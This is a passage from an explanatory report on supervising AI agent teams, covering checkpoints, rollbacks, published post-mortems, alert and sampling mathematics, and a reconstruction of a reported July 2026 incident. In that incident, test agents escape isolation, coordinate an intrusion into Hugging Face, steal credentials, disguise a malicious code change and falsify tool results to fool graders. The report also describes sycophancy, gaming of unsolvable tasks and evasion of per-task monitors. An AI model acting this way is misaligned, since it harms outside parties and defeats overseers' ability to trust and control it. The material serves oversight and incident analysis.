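Long runs also stop for reasons unrelated to a release, such as a server crash. Anthropic's engineers found that restarting from the beginning was expensive and frustrating for users, so they built Research to resume from where the fault occurred. They combined automatic retries with regular checkpoints, which save the state of the run. They also told the agent when a tool was failing so that it could try something else, and found that this worked surprisingly well.

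Suppose each step of a run has a 1% chance of a fault. Without checkpoints, any fault sends the run back to the start:

| Steps in the run | Steps performed on average, restarting from the beginning | Steps performed on average, with a checkpoint after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 173 | 101 |
| 300 | 1,939 | 303 |

For an agent team, the saved state has to include the briefs, the results that have arrived, the subagents still at work and the version. It should also include the model's past outputs. If the software asks the model for a plan again after a crash, the lead agent may divide the job differently and combine results from the old and new plans. Van Dongen and Guardiani describe software that avoids this by recording each model response and reusing it when the run resumes.

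Retries can repeat an action that has already happened. If an agent sends a payment and the system crashes before recording it, the resumed agent may pay again. The usual protection is to attach a unique identifier to the payment and reuse it on every attempt, so that the bank can reject a duplicate. The identifier should be derived from the step in the run rather than the text of the request, because the model might word the second attempt differently, and the bank would then treat it as a new payment.

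### What rollback cannot undo

To roll back a release, the operator sends new work to the old version again. Runs already in progress on the new version are harder to handle, because moving them to the old version creates the same kind of mismatch as an update. The operator has to let them finish, stop them or restart them. If the new version only writes slightly worse reports, its runs can finish. If it sends money to the wrong people, the operator should stop its runs and then decide what to do with each one.

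Rollback cannot reverse what agents have already done outside the system. Suppose a new version of a refund agent pays 5% of customers twice, and engineers notice after 415 runs. Restoring the old prompt does not recover the money from the roughly 21 double payments. Someone has to contact the customers or absorb the loss. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends recording such compensating actions together with both versions, the times, the number of runs affected and the reason for the rollback. As a precaution, the operator can hold payments and emails in a queue for a few hours during a release, which leaves time to cancel them.

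Stored notes can also cause a fault to persist after a rollback. If the bad version saved a false statement about a customer, the old version may read and repeat it. LinkedIn's support system reduces this risk by carrying knowledge between sessions only in versioned files that have passed an evaluation. The operator can then restore the earlier files along with the earlier prompt.

### Post-mortems of quality regressions

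A post-mortem is a company's account of what went wrong and why. Published post-mortems mostly cover failures that users noticed, so they can show how tests miss faults but not how often tests catch them.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests increased that share, which peaked at 16% on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4.

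Anthropic had tested its changes on benchmarks and released them to small groups first. According to the passage Willison quotes, the tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could examine. The three bugs had different symptoms, and nobody connected the complaints on August 29 to that day's routine change. Afterward, Anthropic developed more sensitive tests and began running them continuously on the live system. The bugs were in the servers that run the model, so they would have affected even an operator who had versioned every prompt and tool.

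The clearest case of a harmful prompt change is from April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced two months of complaints about the coding agent to three changes. One was a prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression. After the release, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

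A drop of that size is easy to miss. If it was a drop from 80% to 77%, detecting it reliably would take about 2,900 independent trials of each version. If the new version handled 5% of 10,000 daily runs, reaching that number would take almost six days. Anthropic also released the instruction on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Users had never worked with that model without the instruction, so comparing their complaints before and after the release could not have isolated the instruction's effect.

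Another of the three changes was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted older reasoning again on every later turn, and the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it after 15 days. A regression suite whose tasks all start from an empty history could not have caught it, so the suite should include some runs that stop and resume.

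The remaining change, a lower default for how long the model thinks, was deliberate. Internal tests had correctly shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but many users preferred better results to shorter waits. Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days.

An outside analysis had found signs of trouble in the agent's actions. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found a shift from studying code before changing it toward editing it right away. The post-mortem does not confirm all of Laurenzo's findings, but an operator could track the order of reading and editing without looking at any conversation. Anthropic has since promised to have more employees use the public version, run broad tests on each model for every change to the Claude Code prompt, and gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

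A prompt can also change without anyone editing it. In July 2025 an update to the code behind Grok, xAI's chatbot, restored discarded instructions to its prompt. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Comparing the full text that the model receives before and after a code change would reveal such instructions, which a review of the prompt file alone might miss.

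A bad change can also pass a live trial that measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the figures. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the prompt that night as a quick fix, and the next day it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI now says it will let concerns about behavior block a release even when the figures look good.

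When users reported that Codex was performing worse, OpenAI's engineers tested earlier versions of the program and the prompt changes of the previous two months, and concluded that those changes had not contributed to the decline. They found several smaller problems instead, including weaker results on some older hardware and a bug that made the agent switch languages mid-sentence. An operator who keeps every released version can run the same kind of test when complaints arrive, and may avoid rewriting a prompt that was not at fault.

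## Supervising a team that produces more than people can read

Between releases, someone still has to answer for what the team does but cannot read most of what the agents write. According to figures from Martin and colleagues, the 1,000 agents that reproduced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem wrote about 2 billion tokens in 28.7 hours, or about 19,000 a second. At 250 words a minute, a person reads five or six tokens a second, so keeping up would have taken about 3,500 people reading nonstop.

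Supervisors therefore work from partial views. They ask the lead agent for a summary, watch counts and alerts, and read a sample of transcripts.

### The lead agent's summary

A lead agent can summarize only what has reached its context window. In the run with three missing companies, subagent C left its two timeouts out of its final message, so the lead agent could not have mentioned them. Teams with more layers lose more information. *The Code Agent Orchestra* gives the example of an agent that receives the brief "Build the search feature" and divides the work among its own subagents. The agent at the top never sees those details, so its report to a person is a summary of a summary.

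The summary may also be false. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, half of the teams that had missed files claimed their review was complete.

Asking subagents for more detail can also clutter the lead agent's context window. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026), an article on Martin Fowler's software engineering site, describes a session in which Claude Code ran four subagents to restructure part of a program. The lead agent suggested checking on them, and Garg agreed. The tool it used loaded a subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the lead agent's context window. A second status check did the same. The text stayed there for the rest of the session and competed for the model's attention with information it needed.

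If each transcript had 40,000 tokens and the lead agent then made 50 more model calls, it would have processed the extra 80,000 tokens 50 times, or 4 million tokens, though caching makes repeated text cheaper. Garg had no token counts for the individual calls. The claim that the status checks cost more than the subagents' duplicated reading came from the lead agent's account, and Garg treats it as a hypothesis.

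Garg's remedy was a standing rule against fetching a full transcript to answer a simple question. A supervisor can also look up the status in the trace without adding to the lead agent's context window.

### Counts, alerts and false alarms

Counts of tool calls, errors and tokens cover every run, but many bad runs have ordinary counts. Operators therefore add alarms, which are rules or models that flag a run for a person to review. When bad runs are rare, even an accurate alarm produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a system handles 10,000 runs a day, and in 10 of them an agent does something it should not. The alarm catches 90% of the bad runs and misfires on 1% of the others:

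| | Bad runs | Other runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Alerts | 9 | About 100 | About 109 |

Only 9 of the 109 alerts, or about 8%, are real. At 15 minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes 27 hours a day, more than three people's full-time work. A reviewer who picks ten alerts at random has a 42% chance of finding no real ones, and may start to dismiss alerts without reading them.

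Catching all 10 bad runs would hardly change this, since it would add only one alert. But if the alarm misfired on 0.1% of the other runs instead of 1%, there would be about 19 alerts, nearly half of them real.

It also matters whether the false-alarm rate applies to runs or to single actions. If an alarm checks each of 200 actions in a harmless run and has an independent 1% chance of misfiring on each, it will flag about 87% of such runs. To flag only 1% of them, it could misfire on only about 1 in 20,000 actions.

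The rates in the table are close to those of a real system. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after it responds. With Claude Fable 5, the self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Since June, it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

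These rates measure agreement with another model, so a harmful conversation that both models failed to flag does not count as a miss. The method looks for people misusing Claude. It would be weaker evidence about Claude's own misbehavior, because whatever led the model to act badly might also affect its assessment of that action.

A second check can cut the number of alerts. Suppose another model reviews the 109 alerts, keeps 90% of the real ones and rejects 90% of the false ones. People then receive about 18 alerts, of which 8 are real. However, the second model wrongly rejects one real alert, and it cannot catch runs that the alarm missed.

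Anthropic used two stages like this to search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. At five minutes each, reading those would have taken a person more than 380 working years. The search found four incidents, all already known, and no others as severe.

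An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four. The agent that searched for the relevant records missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, so the scan never checked them. Anthropic discovered the omission while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

A day without alerts can mean that the alarm was not running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in The Next Web, reports that classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractor chats for eleven months. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August risk report also lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were not monitored. Operators can test for such gaps by planting known bad runs in each stream of traffic. If an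 alarm catches 90% of bad runs and the operator plants three a day, a working alarm will miss all three only about once in 1,000 days.

### Reading a random sample

Alarms are set for problems that somebody has thought of. A person who reads whole transcripts can notice others, as Anthropic's testers did with the content farms. But a person can read only a small part of what a team produces.

The chance that a random sample contains at least one example of a behavior follows the formula for pass@k, with transcripts in place of trials. For a behavior present in 1% of transcripts, 300 transcripts give a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A useful shortcut is that a 95% chance takes about 3/p transcripts, where p is the share of transcripts that contain the behavior. The reading times below assume transcripts of 49,400 tokens, the average for the coding transcripts in Peng and colleagues'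 test, which take about two and a half hours each at 250 words a minute:

| How common the behavior is | Transcripts for a 95% chance | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 740 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7,400 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 74,000 hours |

In the middle row, a reader would need nearly four years of full-time work to have a good chance of seeing a single example. People can skim, but then they miss more. A reader who recognizes the behavior only half the time must read twice as many transcripts for the same chance of finding it.

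Supervisors can also conclude too much from a clean sample. A supervisor who reads 300 transcripts and finds no cases of a behavior can be fairly confident that it occurs in less than 1% of all transcripts. If the team produces 10,000 transcripts a day, there could still be up to 100 cases a day.

Sampling works much better when the supervisor knows where a behavior could occur. Suppose an agent makes an improper payment in 1 of 1,000 transcripts, but only 5% of transcripts involve agents that can make payments. Among those, the rate is 1 in 50, so a random sample of about 150 is likely to include at least one case. The supervisor should still read a random sample of the rest, since the list of risky tools may be incomplete.

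Supervisors of a team should sample whole runs rather than individual transcripts. Suppose one subagent copies a customer list into a shared file and another sends the file to an outside address. Each transcript might look reasonable by itself. If the supervisor samples 1% of transcripts independently, the chance of drawing both is 1 in 10,000. Sampling 1% of runs and reading every transcript in them raises that chance to 1 in 100.

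Reading transcripts at random is not a practical way to find the rarest events. If each of Anthropic's four incidents had occupied a single transcript, people would have had to read about 250 million of the 481 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### A thousand agents and one theorem

Anthropic's proof project, published in November 2026, shows how much easier supervision becomes when a computer can check the result. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. The agents had to write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic had already produced one such proof in September:

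| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Direction | A researcher, with a special platform for mathematics | One lead agent, with general tools |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The second team had a newer model and started with 47 smaller results that the first team had proved, so the table does not show how much the extra agents helped. *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) calls the project a show of strength rather than a new proof.

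Anthropic gave the team 60 statements to prove (59 intermediate results and the theorem itself), the definitions they used, and a one-sentence outline of the proof. It prompted the lead agent to divide the work among its 999 helpers. When an agent finished a proof, it submitted the code to a shared repository, where a grader checked it. No researcher steered the run, although the software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left.

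In the September project, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what others had done. In November the agents coordinated through a Postgres database, which can handle many agents writing at once. The database held instructions, tasks and notes, while the repository held code and plans. Records like these also help a supervisor, who can see which agent has claimed each task without interrupting any of them.

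Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no internet access. Its requests to the model, the repository and the database all passed through a gateway outside the sandbox, where the operator could record them beyond the agents' control. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the actions offline. Checking an action before it runs can prevent harm but must be quick, while an offline review can consider what happened before and after the action but may come too late. In Martin and colleagues' account, automated checks covered every action during the run, and people mainly set the statements and the limits beforehand.

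Reading the finished proof at ten lines a minute would take more than 3,000 hours, but nobody has to read it to know that the theorem follows. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, even if the agents wasted half their tokens or wrote false notes to each other. A person still needs to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions match what mathematicians mean, and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. If a faulty definition described numbers that cannot exist, for example, almost any claim about them would be easy to prove.

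Most software is harder to check. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents, without active human intervention, wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into code a computer can run. The compiler can build the Linux operating system on three types of processor. This is a demanding test, but a compiler could pass it and still mistranslate some other program. A research report has no comparable test, so someone has to check each claim against its source, judge the sources and consider what the report left out.

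Even a perfect proof would not show that the agents behaved acceptably. They could have proved the theorem while deleting each other's work or attacking the database, so the project needed the sandboxes and monitors as well as the grader.

### Whether these checks are enough

Many developers find agent teams manageable if they have good traces, quick feedback and tests. Anthropic's engineers said in 2025 that tracing let them diagnose failures systematically. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) recommends reviewing all of an agent's work at first, then giving it more autonomy on each type of task after repeated successes. Some of the company's engineers have given their agents 500 bugs to fix independently. The article also describes ways to conserve scarce human attention. Agents collect their questions so that a person can answer them together, and some teams limit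 how much agents do in a day so that reviewers can keep up.

Others would go further. Yegge (2026), in *Fences, not Sandboxes*, describes building a video game with 50 to 60 agents. Agents running Claude Fable 5 direct the rest, and only they communicate with people. Yegge expects AI systems to be governed by laws rather than by programs that try to contain them. At the online retailer Rakuten, Yusuke Kaji runs agents overnight because Fable 5 notices its own mistakes more often than earlier models did. But Rakuten's account in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* acknowledges that adding agents does not add human judgment.

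These are reports from users of the tools, and Anthropic published several of them to promote its products. They give no error rates. They are reasonable evidence that teams of agents can do useful work under light supervision, particularly where tests catch mistakes and people can reverse them, but weak evidence about rare, serious misbehavior. A developer could easily complete a year of successful projects without encountering any.

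In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (their pursuit of goals that people did not intend) as low. METR assessed that rating in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested to METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

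Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. In March, METR (2026) had agreed with Anthropic that the risk from an earlier model was very low, while noting misbehavior that the company's assessment had missed.

Readers outside these organizations have even less evidence. METR had much better access for its later study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside verification is premature anyway, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might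 try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that a monitor ran on every transcript, but not that the agents are safe when the monitor flags nothing.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems interact, criticizes the developers and many evaluators for mostly judging agents one at a time. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that a group can lack safety properties that each of its members has. In one example, a hacking group used Claude to break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate subagents. Monitoring that looked for harm in each task failed to recognize the campaign. Anderson also cites a result that agents which individually accept correction can form a group that does not. This could happen if each agent stops when told to, but the others take its unfinished work from a shared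 list and continue it.

Copies of one model also tend to behave alike, so a problem that affects one agent may affect many at once. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably from a different family. This is a sensible precaution, but models from different companies also make some of the same errors, as the judges did in Hossain and colleagues' tests.

We don't yet know how often being in a group makes agents behave worse. Agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue, but Anderson notes that they had probably started to misbehave before they found each other. One study that Anderson cites found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is easy to prevent for now. The argument for examining whole runs holds either way, because a reviewer who looked at one task at a time could not see the espionage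 campaign.

The developers and METR can both be right. A team that fixes bugs can be easy to manage because a failed test does little harm and a person can undo a bad change. The same supervision would not justify confidence that agents with access to customer data or payments will never misuse that access. For those agents, narrow permissions and required approval protect an operator more than reading a larger sample of runs does, because these limits apply to every run, including the ones nobody reads.

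### Accountability for instructions that no person wrote

jedi.be's *Trust, Accountability & AI Coding Swarms* (2026) asks who is accountable when agents write 44,000 lines of code that no person has looked at. The question is harder when agents also write the instructions. Suppose a user asks for a competitor's current prices. The lead agent briefs a subagent to "get the prices from the dealer portal", and the subagent logs in with a password that it finds in a shared file. The user never mentioned the portal, and nobody at the operator wrote or saw the brief.

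The agents cannot compensate the competitor or answer for the decision, so the responsibility has to fall on people and companies. The user has the weakest connection to the break-in, because they made an ordinary request and could not see the brief. The operator let the agents read the file, gave them a browser and allowed the lead agent to write briefs that took effect without anyone reading them. The model's developer also shares responsibility if the model used the password despite a clear rule against it.

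In this case the operator is the best candidate, because it could have prevented the login in several ways without predicting the exact brief. It could foresee that an agent with a browser and a password might log in somewhere, even if nobody can foresee every sentence a lead agent will write. The operator has a stronger argument that it couldn't foresee the harm when the harm arises from a combination of harmless briefs, since a careful person could have read and approved each one. Even then, the operator decided what the agents could reach and whether anyone would examine the whole run.

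If a person had to approve every brief, a system with 10,000 runs a day and four subagents per run would produce 40,000 briefs to review. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 42 people eight hours a day, and they would soon stop reading carefully. Garg considered requiring approval for every subagent but dropped the idea, expecting to start approving requests without thinking. Garg kept confirmation only for large batches and for cases where it was unclear which agent owned a file. An approver who has no time to read a brief has little control over it, and blaming that person afterward would mostly protect whoever designed the process.

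Approval is more meaningful for a few consequential actions, such as using a new password, paying money or contacting someone outside the company. The approver needs to see the action itself and the brief behind it, because the lead agent's summary may leave out what makes the action risky.

Writing down a role for each person and agent in advance also helps. Anthropic found that this made it easier to see who was responsible for a task. A list of roles does not cover runs that nobody requested, which may become common. Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, expects agents to start 90% of their sessions themselves within a year or two, according to the company's story in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* series. A named person should therefore be responsible for each event that can start a run, such as an error report or a message in a chat channel.

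The operator can attach that person's name to the trace, along with the names of the people who set the agents' permissions and approved any exceptions. An investigator can then follow the parent links from the login back to the brief, and from the brief to the people named.

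## Reconstructing an incident: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

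The agents organized themselves without an assigned lead. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents investigators sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with it. Other agents later coordinated the attack. A trace with parent links would have shown 1,200 unrelated runs, because none of these agents had started another.

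The attack grew out of many agents' attempts to get a passing score on tasks they could not do. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to their own test, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server, so the two companies could match their records.

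OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. On June 27, for example, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to work out what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigators spoke with nine researchers and used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free, and took no other payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but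 the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

Their two main sources were a copy of the agents' main message board, with about 1.2 million entries, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them all.

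Counting the messages took some work because more than a million of the entries were fragments of files. The investigators grouped these fragments into 5,855 files. Counting each entry as a message would have overstated the traffic by a factor of about 17.

The entries carried names the agents had chosen for themselves, and nothing linked a name to a transcript. To find the author of a message, the investigators had a model search the transcripts for the action that wrote it. They also had a model go through every context window and list the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. Software then matched the two lists to show who had influenced whom.

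Connecting messages to transcripts corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and the investigators first took it for a phase of some large project. They then learned that it was the name of an agent, usually the one that had sent out hundreds of assignments.

The transcripts also had only approximate start and end times, with no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for places where an agent had happened to see the real time, for example in a web server's reply, and estimated the times in between by counting entries. Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at entry 100 and 14:10 at entry 150. Entry 120 is two fifths of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:04. But if entry 110 was a tool call that took eight minutes, the true time of entry 120 would be closer to 14:09.

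To test the method, the investigators hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbors. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. But most of these tests were easy, because known times tend to cluster.

OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions. For ten of them, the investigators had read the times directly from the transcripts, and these were accurate to within seconds. For the other ten, the investigators had estimated the times, and these were accurate to within a few minutes. Ten is a small sample, so some of the unchecked estimates could be badly wrong. The rebuilt timeline is good enough to show that one project began hours before another, but it can't reliably show which of two agents acted first when they acted a minute apart.

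The investigators then needed to know how much of the activity their transcripts contained. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out files, and searched for the origin of each:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent or its script, but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

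They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The 93% figure comes from a sample of 100, so its 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, based on how much activity was lost when agents' environments restarted, gave a similar result.

This check starts from messages on one board, so it can't detect an agent that read the board but never wrote on it, or messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. The investigators found some communication through other channels, which they judged to be a small minority.

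### What the first selection left out

The investigators had much less material at first, starting with about 80 transcripts and receiving about 200 more during the first visit. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in.

A set like that is useful for learning how the attack happened, but not for estimating what share of the agents took part, because agents that stayed out were less likely to be in the set. Using the larger set, the investigators estimated that about 700 of 1,200 agents had joined. Among the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% had joined.

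The first selection also left out most of the attack. During the second visit, the investigators sampled 100 messages, 15 of which concerned Hugging Face. They could find the author of only three of those 15. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the selected transcripts contained roughly 30% of such activity.

A gap of that size hides exchanges between agents, as does sampling single transcripts instead of whole runs. If the writer and reader of a message are missing independently, both sides of an exchange will appear only 9% of the time at 30% coverage, compared with 81% at 90% coverage. After the second visit, the investigators could describe the kinds of messages agents sent but were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was.

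The investigators had asked for broader data on August 3, before that visit. They were willing to go ahead without it if they could state the limitation, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would have taken much longer. After its own test confirmed the gap, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. This time the transcripts came from agents that a simple search had identified as using the main board. They let the investigators put the agents' large projects in order and discover that agents had altered some of the records, both of which a report published after the second visit would have missed.

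Some findings in the final report still come from the earlier work. For example, the evidence that agents often knew the attack was outside their task comes from searches of 10 to 30 transcripts. That is enough to show that many agents wrote this in their reasoning, but not to estimate what share of all 1,200 agents did.

### Gaps and altered records

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or just over 7%, agents deliberately falsified tool results. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The agents wanted to fool an automated grader that they believed would read their transcripts, but OpenAI was not using one. The investigators found no case in which an agent succeeded in rewriting an earlier part of its transcript.

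The 7% is a minimum, because the search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board, and was least likely to find the most skillful alterations. The investigators saw no intermediate attempts at undetectable tampering, and argue that agents working toward it would probably have left some behind. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the same transcripts and search.

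OpenAI's report is more reassuring. It states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless its graders and monitors use a different record. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so the discrepancy remains unresolved.

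Most of the transcripts also had gaps. When an agent's environment restarted, the recent part of its transcript could disappear along with the agent's memory of it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it had found messages it did not remember sending. Other transcripts seem to end too early. One agent had set up an automatic message that arrived about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript stopped.

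The copy of the message board may also be incomplete. OpenAI made it on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the messages. The investigators thought large changes were unlikely, because every earlier attempt to delete a message seemed to have failed and the agents had little reason to try. But the investigators had no transcripts from July 19 to check this against.

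### AI analysts

The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents often managed several layers of subagents. The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behavior, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. In each search, a model marked the most relevant entries and rated them from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, and wrote up its conclusions.

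Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the company had used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. In a passage quoted by Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the company explains that reconstructing the events by hand was impractical, partly because thousands of failed attempts hid the ones that worked.

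The analysts at OpenAI made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered warning a person returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The model's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst, running the same model, to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since the agent had approval from other agents on the board. Judges with correlated errors can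 confirm each other's mistakes in a similar way.

The investigators tried to check the work themselves, but the messages were full of abbreviations and hard to understand without reading long stretches of the surrounding transcript. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. People read some passages chosen at random, but an analyst had selected most of what they read. Such checks can expose a false finding but rarely reveal something the analyst overlooked.

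GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that reading about agents that helped each other might make an analyst more inclined to protect them. They noticed no lies, but were not confident they would have detected any. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that the method would fail completely if models really were scheming together.

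The investigators reply that without AI, a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the available time. They also believe that a person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. Given the volume of text, their case for using AI is convincing, but it doesn't show that the analysts had to run a model that had taken part. OpenAI might not want to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could run another developer's open-weight model on its own computers. Even if that model only reread a sample, its disagreements with the original analysis would show people where to check. People could also label a random sample themselves and measure how often each search was wrong, as an operator would do with an LLM judge. The report doesn't give error rates for most of its searches.

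Some conclusions depend on the analysts more than others. Software counted the messages, and the investigators tested the timestamps against known values. The weakest conclusions are those based on finding little or nothing, such as the investigators' findings that agents rarely tried to deceive people and that none tried to warn anyone. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to evade human reviewers, which offers some support, but an analyst that reads too charitably would also tend to find little.

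### What an investigator needs beforehand

Much of the work in those six days went into rebuilding facts that the system could have recorded at the time:

| What the investigators lacked | What would have supplied it |
|---|---|
| The time of each action | A timestamp for every model and tool call, from a clock outside the agents' control |
| The author and readers of each message | A separate identity for each agent in the logs of every shared service |
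| Activity lost in restarts | A copy of each transcript that leaves the agent's machine as the agent works |
| Certainty that tool results were genuine | A second record of each call, made by a system that the agents cannot reach |
| A complete list of the agents involved | An index of all runs, with the reason each one ended |
| A way to rerun the main model | A secured copy of the model and its test environment |

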